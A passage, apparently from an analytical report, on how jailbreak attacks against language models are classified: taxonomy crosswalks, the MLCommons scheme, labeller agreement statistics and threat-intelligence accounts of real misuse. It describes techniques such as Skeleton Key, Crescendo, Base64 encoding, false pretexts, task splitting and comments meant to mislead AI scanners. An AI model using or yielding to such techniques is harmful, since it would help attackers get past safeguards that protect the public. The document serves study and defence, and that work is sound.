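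| HiddenLayer 2026, techniques and tactics | Pretexting: overlapping | Crescendo: exact | Obfuscation: broader |
| 0DIN, techniques | Absent | Escalating: exact | Base64: narrower |
| Innodata 2024, techniques and strategies | Skeleton key: exact | Gradual steering: exact | Payload smuggling: overlapping |

Innodata itself classified Skeleton Key, and MITRE and HiddenLayer use the name Crescendo. The other matches are inferences from the publishers' definitions, and some are debatable. For example, MITRE describes instruction override as phrasing that tries to supersede earlier constraints. Skeleton Key's new rule supersedes the model's refusals, but a strict reader could object that it leaves the earlier rules in place.

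Gradual escalation is the easiest of the three to match, with four exact labels, and Skeleton Key is the hardest. Only 22 days after Microsoft's post, Innodata listed Skeleton Key under "Modifying Model Instructions", beside "ignore previous instructions" and stop sequences. The grouping is reasonable because in each case the user inserts something that changes how the model treats its instructions. But Skeleton Key adds a rule without cancelling any, so it doesn't match 0DIN's technique "Ignore Previous Instructions". The strategy above that technique, "Prompt Injection", is broad enough to include both.

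Innodata and 0DIN probably aren't independent evidence for that family. Their lists both contain "unreal computing", "opposite world", "claim authority" and "forum posts", so they are likely to derive from the same earlier list.

HiddenLayer's "Pretexting" label covers made-up justifications for a restricted request. It fits the versions of Skeleton Key in which Russinovich told the model that its users had training in ethics and safety, but not those in which the model accepted the new rule without being given a reason.

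The publishers all recognise encoding but disagree about what it covers. MITRE's strategy includes translation and euphemism. Innodata's "payload smuggling" also includes translation, but it is defined as hiding a command inside an innocent-looking prompt, so it may not cover a message written entirely in Base64, which has no innocent part. 0DIN puts misspellings and synonyms under "Stylizing", separate from codes. Microsoft's definition might class the Italian researchers' requests in verse as encoding, but they match 0DIN's "Poetry" technique, which belongs to its fictionalizing category.

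### How to build a crosswalk

The table came from a procedure that works for any pair of schemes:

1. Record the edition and date of each scheme. NIST, for example, posted a corrected PDF of its 2025 taxonomy in April of that year and has since noted an error on one page.
2. Describe the attack without using its name. Write down who sends the text, what form the request takes, how many turns the attack needs, and whether each turn depends on the model's last answer.
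3. In each scheme, find the level that describes how prompts work, and ignore fields for harms, motives and severity.
4. Read the definitions and examples at that level, and choose the narrowest label that covers the whole attack. If none does, take the closest partial match or write "absent".
5. Mark the match as exact, broader, narrower, overlapping or absent.
6. Note who made the match, the publisher or the person building the table, and give the reason in a line.

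MITRE, like Microsoft, has changed a definition without changing the label. An older wording of AML.T0054, reproduced in insidejob's *LLM Jailbreak*, defined a jailbreak as putting the model into a state in which it would respond freely, past any controls. The current wording requires only that the model produce output it should have withheld. Skeleton Key meets both definitions. A single encoded question arguably meets only the current one, because it gets one answer and leaves the model otherwise unchanged.

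Labels from different schemes are interchangeable only when they match exactly. MITRE's "Multi-turn escalation / Crescendo" and HiddenLayer's "Crescendo" both match gradual escalation exactly, so a reader can treat them as the same label. MITRE's "instruction override" and NIST's "competing objectives" are broader labels that both include Skeleton Key, but NIST's also includes role-play, which MITRE lists separately, so a finding about one may be false of the other.

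Published mappings show that people who follow a procedure can still label the same attack differently. ai-blackteam's *MITRE ATLAS*, the documentation of a small testing tool, assigns variants of the "Do Anything Now" prompt to both jailbreak (AML.T0054) and direct prompt injection. AdversaryPilot's *MITRE ATLAS AI Red Teaming Planner* assigns the same attack to prompt injection alone. A search of both tools' results for AML.T0054 would therefore find the attack only in ai-blackteam's. It would also miss ai-blackteam's encoding attack, which the tool files under direct injection and obfuscation. MITRE's definitions overlap enough to permit all of these choices, so a search of ATLAS-coded reports for jailbreaks should include at least AML.T0051 (prompt injection), AML.T0054 and AML.T0068 (obfuscation).

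### Where crosswalks go wrong

The commonest mistake is to match labels by name. Security vocabulary is small, and publishers reuse it for quite different things:

| Name | One meaning | Another meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic | An attacker's aim at one stage of an operation (MITRE) | A single disclosed jailbreak (0DIN) |
| Meta-prompting | Asking the model itself to come up with jailbreaks (Innodata) | Giving the model a reasoning procedure that the attacker wrote (HiddenLayer) |
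| Goal hijacking | A technique under "Re-storying" (0DIN) | A result of an attack, like information leakage (Unit 42) |
| Privilege escalation | Claiming a high-privilege role in a prompt (Innodata) | Gaining higher permissions on a system (MITRE) |

The row on goal hijacking also contains a worse mistake, matching a technique to a harm. Palo Alto Networks' *New Frontier of GenAI Threats* sorts attacks by impact, on the grounds that techniques change and most practitioners care more about consequences. It maps more than 30 techniques to its impact categories, and one technique can lead to several impacts. If a crosswalk equated "encoding" with "information leakage" because one encoded message had extracted a system prompt, it would wrongly classify an encoded request for an insulting rhyme as information leakage.

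MITRE ATLAS uses the word "technique" for nearly everything below a tactic, including "Extract LLM System Prompt", which is named after what the attacker gets, and "Societal Harm", which is a harm. This makes it easy to assume, wrongly, that every label with an ATLAS technique identifier names a method of attack, which is the sense of "technique" required for a crosswalk.

Adding up counts from different schemes is also misleading. CrowdStrike's 220, Cisco's 40 and 0DIN's 43 come to 303, which overstates the number of known ways to jailbreak a model. Cisco's 40 cover attacks on AI systems of every sort, and many of 0DIN's techniques presumably appear in CrowdStrike's catalogue too. 0DIN also counts Base64, hexadecimal, Morse code and ROT13 as four techniques, while MITRE groups them into one strategy that also includes translation.

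Counts from a single publisher also need care. CrowdStrike put its total at over 150 in one article, more than 185 in March 2026 and more than 220 in July, after announcing 18 additions on July 7. The growth of about a fifth between March and July measures the cataloguers' work, and attackers may have known some of the methods long before. HiddenLayer's June 2026 changelog lists three techniques added and seven removed or demoted, which lowered its total by four but did not reduce the methods available to attackers.

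### What coarse categories are good for

OWASP's single heading is still useful for a risk register, which needs entries that a company can assign to someone and that will still make sense next year. "Prompt injection" has topped OWASP's list through three editions, and registers that use it didn't have to change when HiddenLayer renamed "Templating". Auditors and suppliers also probably know OWASP's list already, but may not know a term like "Payload Smuggling".

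Vendors with detailed taxonomies also have a broad level for the same purpose. In *The New Baseline for AI Security*, Cisco expects executives to work with objectives, security leaders with techniques, and engineers with subtechniques. CrowdStrike recommends its broad classes to busy teams because the classes are quick to teach and make incoming reports easy to sort.

A coarse heading is much less useful for deciding whether a defence works. A detector that reads each message separately might catch an encoded request and miss an escalation spread over ten harmless-looking questions, yet the register would list both attacks under the same heading. Parker and colleagues suggest placing their taxonomy under the prompt-injection categories of OWASP and MITRE. A company could do the same in its register, with OWASP's heading for the board and the technique labels below it for the people who run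 the tests.

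## Classifying prompts so that different people give the same label

MLCommons published a scheme in February 2026 to prevent the inconsistent labelling that MITRE's overlapping definitions allow. Each prompt should fit exactly one category, and people working separately should all choose the same one. MLCommons (2026) described the release as groundwork, not yet a benchmark. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), published in October, used the scheme to choose attacks and report results.

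### The MLCommons scheme

The scheme covers attacks an ordinary user can carry out in one message, without access to the model's internals. Maple and colleagues exclude multi-turn conversations, indirect prompt injection, tampering with training data, flaws in the surrounding software, and scams that depend on deceiving people. They also exclude attacks that work by switching languages, which MLCommons had tested in an earlier version of its benchmark.

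They set six requirements for the scheme:

1. It covers single prompts only, so that testers can attribute a failure to the prompt.
2. Its top-level categories describe how a prompt gets past the safeguards, whatever harm follows.
3. Each prompt belongs to exactly one of the lowest-level categories, or "leaves".
4. Each category divides into subcategories by a single criterion.
5. Each category contains concrete prompts that testers can run.
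6. Together, the categories span the main kinds of attack.

Maple and colleagues list translation among the kinds of attack that the sixth requirement covers, which seems inconsistent with leaving out attacks across languages.

The requirement that each prompt fit only one leaf is the most demanding of the six. Without it, a prompt could count towards two categories, which would inflate the benchmark's apparent coverage and make releases hard to compare. Maple and colleagues judged that none of eight earlier prompt-focused schemes met more than three of the requirements. They judged that their own scheme met all six, but they also wrote the requirements. Only a test with independent labellers can show whether people choose the same leaf for the same prompt.

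The scheme has four families, eight categories and 17 leaves.

| Family | What the user does | Categories | How the pupil might do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Changes the wording or spelling but keeps the meaning | Plain perturbations; transferable perturbations | Misspells the words that the filter looks for |
| Encoding abuse | Puts the request in a code or a rigid format | Encoding and Unicode tricks; wrappers and schemas | Sends the quiz question in Base64 |
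| Overt carriers | Openly tells the model to set its rules aside or play a part | Direct overrides; role-play and templates | Asks for a teacher reading from the answer sheet |
| Composition and ordering | Arranges harmless and harmful parts within one message | Content framing and deception; fragment assembly | Splits the question into pieces for the assistant to join |

Families are too coarse for comparing results, because categories in the same family can have very different success rates. In the October benchmark, Maple and colleagues ran eleven attacks against eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. On average, role-play and templates drew unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and wrappers and schemas 32.8%. Direct overrides, from the same family as role-play, and encoding tricks, from the same family as wrappers, each averaged between 12.0% and 14.9%. The category figures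 also need care, since with eleven attacks spread over seven categories, at least three categories must rest on a single attack each.

### Drafting categories and sorting attacks

Maple and colleagues alternated between drafting categories from theory and sorting examples. They did this because a scheme drafted from theory can fail to fit the attacks people use, while one built only from examples may leave out attacks missing from the collection.

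They first searched four academic databases and several curated online lists for work from 2015 to 2025, and kept sources that described a reusable kind of single-prompt attack in enough detail to classify it. Under a separate rule, they also included attacks that had quickly become prominent, for example through press coverage.

They then drafted the four families from existing taxonomies and practitioners' knowledge, and placed each collected attack in a leaf according to its dominant mechanism. They flagged any attack that fitted two leaves or none, or that made a leaf so broad it became a catch-all. They first tried tightening the definitions. If that failed, they split or merged categories and recorded the criterion for doing so. After each change, they sorted the whole collection again.

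A few attacks may still not fit any existing branch. Maple and colleagues give the example of a prompt that exploits the limit on how much text a model can process at once. They write down what is new about such an attack, draft a branch for it and look for other attacks that use the same trick. They keep the branch only if it explains something the existing ones don't.

The process stops when a full round produces no new categories, splits or merges. By then, each category must describe a different mechanism, every lowest-level category must contain at least one real attack, and every collected attack must have exactly one place. The scheme must also be small and clear enough for practitioners to use. Meeting these conditions shows that the people who built the scheme can place every attack, but it doesn't require checking that outsiders would place the attacks the same way.

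### Hard cases

Suppose the pupil asks the assistant to play a librarian who reads Base64, then supplies the quiz question in Base64. Maple and colleagues would file this prompt under its dominant mechanism, or leave it out if neither mechanism clearly dominates. But which one dominates may depend on the target. The encoding probably matters most if the school filters incoming messages, but the persona might matter more if it doesn't. Maple and colleagues want the category to depend only on the prompt's visible properties, which are the same in both cases.

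Skeleton Key needs two messages, so it falls outside the scheme. A user could put the new rule and the harmful request into one message, and that version would probably belong to overt carriers, which include explicit attempts to override safety constraints. If the message also justified the rule, a labeller could argue for content framing instead. The one-message version may also be a different attack, because in the original the model has already accepted the rule when the request arrives. A success rate for one version is therefore weak evidence about the other.

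Requests in verse are hard to classify too. A poem rewords the request, which suggests perturbation, but it also puts the request into a rigid form, which suggests encoding abuse.

Labellers will probably disagree most often about whether a perturbation is plain or transferable. Plain perturbations are edits made by hand for one prompt. Transferable ones come from automated rewriting or long trial and error, and the attacker means to reuse them. The same misspelling could be either kind. Maple and colleagues planned a labelling guide with inclusion and exclusion cues for every leaf, but a labeller who sees only the prompt still can't tell how the attacker came up with the misspelling.

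### What the exclusions cost

Maple and colleagues give each prompt one label so that different organisations can build comparable test sets and track results from one release to the next. They therefore exclude mixed prompts, which they plan to cover in a later extension. They also exclude multi-turn attacks because the attacker adapts to the model's answers, which makes a single instance hard to label and a test hard to control. Both exclusions make sense for a benchmark, but they leave out a large share of what attackers do.

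*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) shows how common mixed attacks can be. In a red-teaming exercise at Sapienza University of Rome, 48 master's students each had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. Nobody told them to keep to one technique at a time, and most of the 1,364 conversations they produced used more than one. The most effective pair, which succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations, was a prefix that steers how the model begins its answer and a harmless goal set beside a harmful one. The students were beginners attacking a weak model, so the rates don't carry over to commercial systems.

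The best evidence on multi-turn attacks comes from Cisco, where Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 proprietary models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. The models ranked differently on the two tests, so someone who chose a model on single-prompt results alone could pick one that does worse against multi-turn attacks.

### What academic schemes sort by

Academic schemes also tend to describe mechanisms, but they differ in where they look for them. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) identified two ways a model's training fails. One is "competing objectives", the conflict between instruction-following and safety training that NIST still uses as a family. The other is "mismatched generalisation", in which the request takes a form, such as Base64, that the model can read but that its safety training didn't cover. However, two classes are very few for a labelling scheme,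 and the labeller has to infer what went wrong inside the model.

Giarrusso and colleagues classify attacks by how the user influences the model. They have seven families:

- Impersonation and fictional scenarios cover role-play, stories and harmless-looking pretexts.
- Privilege escalation covers claims of special permissions, such as a "developer mode".
- Persuasion covers evidence, flattery, urgency and threats.
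- Cognitive overload buries the request in a complicated or very long task.
- Encoding and obfuscation disguise the text.
- Goal-conflicting attacks give the model incompatible aims.
- Data poisoning misleads the model through what has already appeared in the conversation.

MLCommons and the Sapienza taxonomy use "data poisoning" differently, so matching their categories by name can be misleading. MLCommons uses the term for tampering with training data, which it excludes. The Sapienza family of that name includes gradual escalation over several turns, the same idea as Crescendo.

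Other researchers classify attacks by how the attacker produced the prompt and what access that took. According to Giarrusso and colleagues, the taxonomy that Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built from 17 attacks separates prompts that people write from prompts that a program optimises. Researchers also commonly separate "white-box" attacks, which need access to the model's internals, from "black-box" attacks, which need only its answers. These labels are more useful for judging who could develop an attack than who could use it, since an attacker can optimise a prompt on an open model and then try it on a closed one.

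Shvets (2026), of Palo Alto Networks, drew on 932 security studies to classify attacks on a grid of four kinds of target and six kinds of technique, rather than in a single tree. The grid is useful for finding gaps because it shows that three leading benchmarks fill separate cells that make up at most a quarter of it. The underlying taxonomy has 507 leaves, of which 106 come from reasoning about possible threats and have no published attack. MLCommons would have to delete those 106 because its stopping rules require a real example for every leaf.

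The table classifies five attacks under three of these schemes. The placements are inferences from the schemes' definitions, except for the match between encoding and mismatched generalisation, which comes from Giarrusso and colleagues.

| Attack | MLCommons | Wei and colleagues | Sapienza |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question in Base64 | Encoding abuse | Mismatched generalisation | Encoding and obfuscation |
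| Teacher reading the answer sheet | Overt carriers | Competing objectives | Impersonation |
| Librarian who reads Base64 | Whichever mechanism dominates, or excluded | Both | Impersonation, and encoding and obfuscation |
| Skeleton Key in two messages | Excluded | Competing objectives | Goal-conflicting, plus persuasion if the user gives a reason |
| Gradual escalation | Excluded | Unclear | Data poisoning |

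### One label or several

Giarrusso and colleagues give a conversation as many labels as apply. This describes mixed attacks accurately and lets researchers study which techniques work well together. It also spares labellers from having to pick one main technique, a choice on which they often differ. *CTI2TTP* (2026), a study of how people label attackers' techniques in threat-intelligence reports, lists sentences that describe two actions as one source of disagreement, because annotators differed over which action was primary.

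When a conversation can have several labels, the category totals exceed the number of conversations. Across the Sapienza families and two extra categories (automatic attacks and no technique), the 1,364 conversations are counted 2,457 times and the 185 successes 330 times. Impersonation has a success rate of 15.1%, but some of those successes may be due to another technique in the same conversation. With one label per prompt, each success counts once, and a benchmark can balance its sample across categories.

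One label per prompt is better for a benchmark, provided that the publisher says how many mixed prompts the rule excluded. Incident records and red-team reports should keep several labels, because dropping one permanently loses information. An analyst can still mark one label as the main technique and use it when only one is needed.

Readers can compare the two kinds of report by looking at techniques that attackers used alone. Giarrusso and colleagues provide some of these figures. When students used only one technique, short trigger phrases succeeded in 12 of 41 conversations and gradual escalation in 12 of 36. Only the trigger phrases have a counterpart in the MLCommons scheme.

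### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of prompts to which two people give the same label. It flatters them, because two people who labelled at random would sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two people label 100 prompts as either role-play or encoding. Each person uses each label 50 times, and they agree on 80 prompts. By chance they would both choose role-play for 25% of the prompts and both choose encoding for another 25%, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.60.

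Now suppose each teacher labels 90 prompts as role-play and 10 as encoding, and they again agree on 80. Chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, and kappa falls to about −0.11. The low figure is fair because the teachers never agree that a prompt is encoding.

Kappa can also be misleadingly low when one label is much more common than the other. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026), two annotators checking one step of an automated judge's work agreed in 83.3% of cases, but kappa was only 0.341 because there were few negative cases. The paper also reports an adjusted kappa of 0.666, which assumes 50% chance agreement. Well-known styles such as role-play dominate many jailbreak collections, so a report on technique labels should give the raw agreement and the number of prompts under each label as well as kappa.

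Agreement is harder to calculate when a prompt can have more than one label. If one annotator writes "role-play" and another writes "role-play, encoding", they agree about role-play but not about the full set. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), a study of failures in systems of several AI agents, calculates agreement in two ways, for the exact combination of labels and for each label as a yes-or-no question. Both use Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

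### How well people agree

Most published agreement figures for jailbreaks concern the model's answers. Three annotators who judged 100 answers for *JailMeter* (2026) reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.86. In the October benchmark, nine reviewers judged whether 40 answers were unsafe, and Maple and colleagues report a reliability of 0.88 without naming the statistic. Neither figure measures whether people agree on techniques. A reviewer can see that an answer is harmful without knowing whether the prompt used a perturbation or an encoding trick.

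The October paper gives no figure for how closely people agreed on technique labels, although consistent labelling was a main purpose of the scheme. Outsiders can't easily measure agreement with the benchmark's own prompts, because MLCommons keeps those private to stop developers from training against them. The main text of *Guarding the Guardrails* also gives no agreement figure for its labels.

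MLCommons could require sufficient agreement between labelers before it finishes a scheme. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) describes a method that does this for taxonomies of errors by AI agents. Four language models label the same records, and the method revises the categories until the average kappa between pairs of models reaches 0.75, or until five rounds have passed. The models also discuss their labels, which probably raises agreement, so a kappa of 0.75 here is less impressive than the same score from people who label independently.

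Results from neighbouring fields suggest how much agreement a jailbreak scheme might achieve. In *CTI2TTP*, annotators decided whether each technique was present in two sets of threat reports, and reached kappas of 0.76 and 0.74. In *Repair or Resample?*, three people labelled 536 failures, and kappa for one category, which covered repeated or stalled progress, was only 0.374. The researchers then wrote an explicit rule for that category. A weak category can go unnoticed in an overall figure, so a scheme's publisher should report agreement for each category.

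### Language models as labellers

Labelling thousands of prompts by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly use language models to do it. Vague categories are still a problem when a model does the labelling. *Why2Speak* (2026), which sorts an AI system's interventions into types such as factual correction, points out that an automatic labeller can't be more reliable than the scheme it applies. Agreement between its two human annotators had a kappa of only 0.23, even after the researchers removed items that either annotator had marked "none".

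*The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) used six models to label harmful requests by type of cyber-attack. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was at least 0.60 for narrow categories such as keylogging and password cracking, and 0.37 for the broad category "malware". Although these labels describe hazards, the pattern probably applies to techniques too. Across all categories, kappa was 0.053, barely above chance. The paper attributes this to the large number of categories and a strict way of counting, but agreement this low is still a poor basis for settling labels by majority vote.

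Giarrusso and colleagues tested whether giving a model their taxonomy would help it detect jailbreaks. They used 91 successful attacks from the student exercise, leaving out attacks on the system prompt and similar restrictions because the user's intent was hard to judge. GPT-5 classified the user's messages as a jailbreak attempt or not, once with the taxonomy in its instructions and once without.

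| Result | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Detected both times | 58 |
| Detected only with the taxonomy | 13 |
| Detected only without the taxonomy | 2 |
| Missed both times | 18 |

With the taxonomy, GPT-5's detection rate rose from 65.9% to 78.0%. If the taxonomy made no difference, a split as uneven as 13 to 2 would occur less than 1% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the test included no harmless conversations, so a detector that called everything a jailbreak would have scored 100%. The long list of techniques may have made GPT-5 more likely to call any conversation a jailbreak. A fair test would also count how many harmless conversations it mislabeled with and without the list.

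In a second experiment, GPT-5 had to name the techniques. Giarrusso and colleagues measured recall, the share of the human annotators' labels that the model also gave. With the taxonomy, average recall rose from 0.22 to 0.26 for families, from 0.14 to 0.20 for the level below, and from 0.17 to 0.23 for the most detailed level. Recall doesn't penalise wrong labels, so a model could improve its score by naming more techniques.

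The comparison wasn't quite even, because without the taxonomy GPT-5 answered in its own words and the researchers had to match its answers to their categories. They also asked it only for techniques likely to make the model comply in its next answer, whereas the human labels covered the whole conversation, so the narrower question, rather than GPT-5's ability, may explain some of the missing labels. Newer models may do better, but GPT-5 missed about three-quarters of the family labels even when given the definitions, so a report that relies on a model's technique labels should include how often people agreed with them.

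## What threat-intelligence reports say about jailbreaks in real misuse

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft publish reports on people who misuse AI models. These reports are the main public evidence of jailbreaks outside tests, but they are meant to describe whole operations, such as spying campaigns or scams. A report may describe the jailbreak in only a sentence, often in ordinary prose, and readers have to work out the technique from that.

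### What each company can see

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The investigators worked mainly from activity on Claude accounts, so they could see both the requests and the refusals, which a reader needs to identify a technique. They cannot directly see what happens to an influence operation's material after it leaves Claude, so they rely on public sources and other companies' data for that.

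Google draws on a wider range of evidence. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) uses data from Gemini, the group's own research and the work of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The 16 November edition also covers misuse of other companies' AI tools. Some of Google's cases may therefore come from a victim's network, where investigators might find the attacker's tools but no record of the prompts.

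OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) names its eight case studies by purpose, with headings such as "Romance Scams" and "Covert IO" (influence operations). None of the headings refers to a method of bypassing safeguards. The accompanying announcement, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), notes that attackers seldom use only one platform and may use different AI models at different stages.

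Microsoft can see an operation from the victim's side. In July 2026 its threat-intelligence team described a method of stealing data and delivering malware that it called CaptiveCrunch. Anthropic later reported that a Russian espionage group had used this method on people using hotel WiFi networks, and had used Claude to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. Anthropic calls the group GTG-20006 and says the evidence fits public reporting that links it to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian state group. The two reports share almost no vocabulary, so a reader who counted incidents by name could easily count this one twice.

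### Different words for similar conduct

The false professional pretext is one of the easier techniques to recognise. In a case Google described in November 2025, a user asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a computer system that someone had already broken into. Gemini declined, but it provided useful information after the user claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, a legal hacking competition. The user kept up this story for several weeks while working on phishing, exploitation and web shells, which are hidden scripts for controlling a server. Google then disabled the user's accounts and other assets.

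Google (2025) uses the word "pretext" for the cover stories of attackers who posed as students or researchers. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group used the term "persona-driven jailbreaking" for a case in which a group called UNC2814 relied on a false security-expert role. The two terms may describe much the same thing, but a reader using the MLCommons scheme would probably classify a pretext as content framing and a persona as role-play, which belong to different families.

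Splitting a task into harmless-looking parts has even more names. Anthropic describes an Iranian operator, GTG-30006, as "decomposing projects into individually benign web-development requests" to build phishing tools, and later says that the user "fragmented the work". The operator used Claude to build and test tools. A group in Yemen developing guided weapons "split their work across multiple sessions". It test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and Anthropic has no evidence that it fielded a working weapon.

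Splitting a task across sessions differs from "fragment assembly" in the MLCommons scheme, although the two look similar. In fragment assembly, the user puts all the pieces into one message and the model joins them. When a task is split across sessions, the user joins the pieces afterwards. A detector that reads one conversation at a time might catch fragment assembly, but it is much less likely to catch a split task because no single session contains the whole of it.

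Some descriptions are too vague to classify. In one case, a police-linked user in China asked Claude for a weekly report on suppressing unrest. Claude first refused, but later produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". Anthropic says that the refusal was "overcome on further prompting", which could mean that the user reworded the request, invented a justification or asked again. The first two are different techniques, and asking again hardly counts as one.

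The table compares four of these cases. The matches in the third column are inferences from the publishers' definitions.

| Case | Publisher's wording | Closest technique label | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag story | "Pretext" (Google) | HiddenLayer's "Pretexting" | Several weeks of use for phishing and exploitation |
| Iranian phishing tools | "Decomposing", "fragmented" (Anthropic) | No close match in MLCommons | Tools built and tested |
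| Election-manipulation platform in Malaysia | "Negotiated sanitized wording" (Anthropic) | MITRE's obfuscation strategy, which includes euphemism | About a thousand fake accounts, with no evidence of spread to real communities |
| Chinese report on unrest | "Overcome on further prompting" (Anthropic) | Impossible to tell | Guidance naming ten people |

"Role-play" is probably the most misleading word in these reports. One user in China had Claude play a hostile reviewer and criticise a weapons proposal. Another had it play an Arabic-speaking expert who checked messages meant to recruit informants. Anthropic presents both roles as ways to improve the work, and neither necessarily got past a refusal. In a dating-app scam, by contrast, the instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion chatbot, so the role helped hide the fraud. Counting every mention of "role-play" in the report as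 a jailbreak would include all three cases.

### Misuse without a jailbreak

Many of the safeguards that attackers evade in these reports are controls on who may use the service, rather than part of the model itself. Users hide their location to get around regional bans, open accounts under false identities, or steal other customers' API keys, the credentials that give software access to a model. Those who gain access in these ways still face the same refusals from the model as everyone else.

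Attackers can also avoid a refusal by choosing a different model. Anthropic found that the developer of a platform for life-science researchers had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. In another case, a researcher planning experiments on avian influenza used only Anthropic's weakest class of models, because safety classifiers blocked such work on the stronger ones. Jailbreak technique labels don't apply to either case, because neither user had to trick a model into answering.

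*Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) summarises Google's September report, which includes an attack that went from a cloud break-in to mass credential theft in under six hours. The attackers used a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of agent instructions. Mitchell mentions no jailbreak in that case. The report also describes malware with code comments meant to make AI security scanners fail or skip the malicious part. This is indirect prompt injection, which counts as a jailbreak only under Microsoft's broader definition.

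### Why the reports give cases and not rates

Calculating an attack success rate requires the number of successes and the number of attempts, but threat-intelligence reports seldom give either. Anthropic's account of the Iranian operator comes closest. Claude refused nine out of ten direct requests that were overtly malicious, but the safeguards "performed less consistently" once the user split the work. Anthropic gives no figure for the split requests, so readers can't calculate how much splitting the work changed the refusal rate.

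A second case shows why the missing attempts matter. An AI lab covertly collecting Claude's answers to train its own model sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for making Claude reveal its reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority. The lab then ran a much larger campaign using the techniques that had worked. If Anthropic had seen only the larger campaign, those techniques would have looked typical of what attackers try, and Claude would have looked easy to jailbreak.

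Misuse that nobody detects is also missing from these reports, and detection can depend on luck. Anthropic found a political campaign in Kenya after OpenAI shared a tip about similar activity on OpenAI's platform. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists detection tools, an enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources among the ways the company finds cases. A change in any of these could change the number of reported cases even if attackers did nothing differently.

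Each company also sees only some of the misuse. According to Mitchell, as of September 2026 Google had not observed interactive AI bots working successfully in live influence campaigns. That same month, Anthropic described an operation that had used Claude to pose as an Iranian activist in live political conversations with the activist's contacts. Both statements may be true, because Google's covered only successful use and Anthropic could not confirm how much genuine engagement the wider campaign attracted. But someone who read only Google's statement would probably have concluded that nobody was using AI this way.

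Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. An old prompt used by a thousand people would not qualify, however often it worked. A company also has a reason not to disclose a technique it cannot yet block.

These problems remain even with a large dataset. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose these accounts from a larger number because the records were detailed enough to classify. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. They attribute the rise partly to changes in attackers' behaviour, but accept that better detection may have contributed.

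Guru and colleagues refer to the 832 accounts as 832 actors, but the dataset may represent fewer people because one person can have many accounts. The operator of a fake-news scheme in Bangladesh, for example, rotated through 29. The dataset also does not show how many requests each person made before getting an answer.

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how far these effects can distort the picture. Suppose that attackers try two techniques on one company's model for a year:

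| | False pretext | Split task |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 200 |
| Successes | 100 | 80 |
| Success rate | 10% | 40% |
| Successes the company detects | 50 | 10 |
| Cases it publishes | 5 | 1 |

The number of published cases is the product of four things:

published cases = attempts × success rate × share detected × share published

For false pretexts this is 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.10, or 5. For split tasks it is 200 × 0.40 × 0.125 × 0.10, or 1. The company reports false pretexts five times as often, although splitting the task is four times as likely to work, because people try false pretexts more often and the company is more likely to notice a false story in one conversation than a task spread over many. A reader who knows only the 5 and the 1 can't calculate the success rates.

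Threat-intelligence reports can include cases where a safeguard worked, so it would be wrong to count every case as a safeguard failure. For example, Anthropic began one of its biology investigations because a classifier had blocked a request for help with a grant application.

### Laboratory tests and forum posts

Security vendors also use "threat intelligence" for teams that run their own experiments. Unit 42's article on Bad Likert Judge reports a test in which researchers wrote the attacks and chose the models. Cisco's comparisons of single-prompt and multi-turn attacks are also tests. These tests can measure a success rate, but they are not evidence that any criminal has used the techniques.

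The two kinds of evidence can also appear together, as when Anthropic released new tests of what AI models can do in weapons development alongside its case studies. The tests measure a model's abilities under conditions that Anthropic set, while the case studies describe what users tried to do for their own reasons. If the publisher's researchers chose the target and wrote the prompts, the result is a test, whatever the team is called.

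Counts of forum mentions are a third kind of evidence, and the weakest for judging whether a jailbreak works, because they measure only how much people discuss it. One seller can post the same advertisement on ten forums, and complaints that a prompt has stopped working are counted the same way as praise. Someone with an effective private jailbreak also has good reason not to mention it.

Advertisements can also misrepresent what is for sale. In its February 2026 report, covered in ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*, Google found sellers offering jailbroken public models as custom-built tools. A count of "criminal AI models" based on such advertisements could include the same commercial model under several names.

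Prices are a little more informative because they reflect what sellers think buyers will pay. Mitchell reports that average marketplace prices for stolen credentials to AI services more than doubled in 2026. That suggests strong demand for access, but it doesn't show demand for jailbreaks, since a stolen account normally comes with the model's safeguards intact.

### What tests cannot show

Even a single documented case is valuable because it shows that someone outside the laboratory uses a technique, while a test can show only that the technique works on a particular target. The capture-the-flag story is not sophisticated, and a benchmark might give it one prompt among hundreds, but Google's case shows that a real attacker found it useful enough to keep using for weeks.

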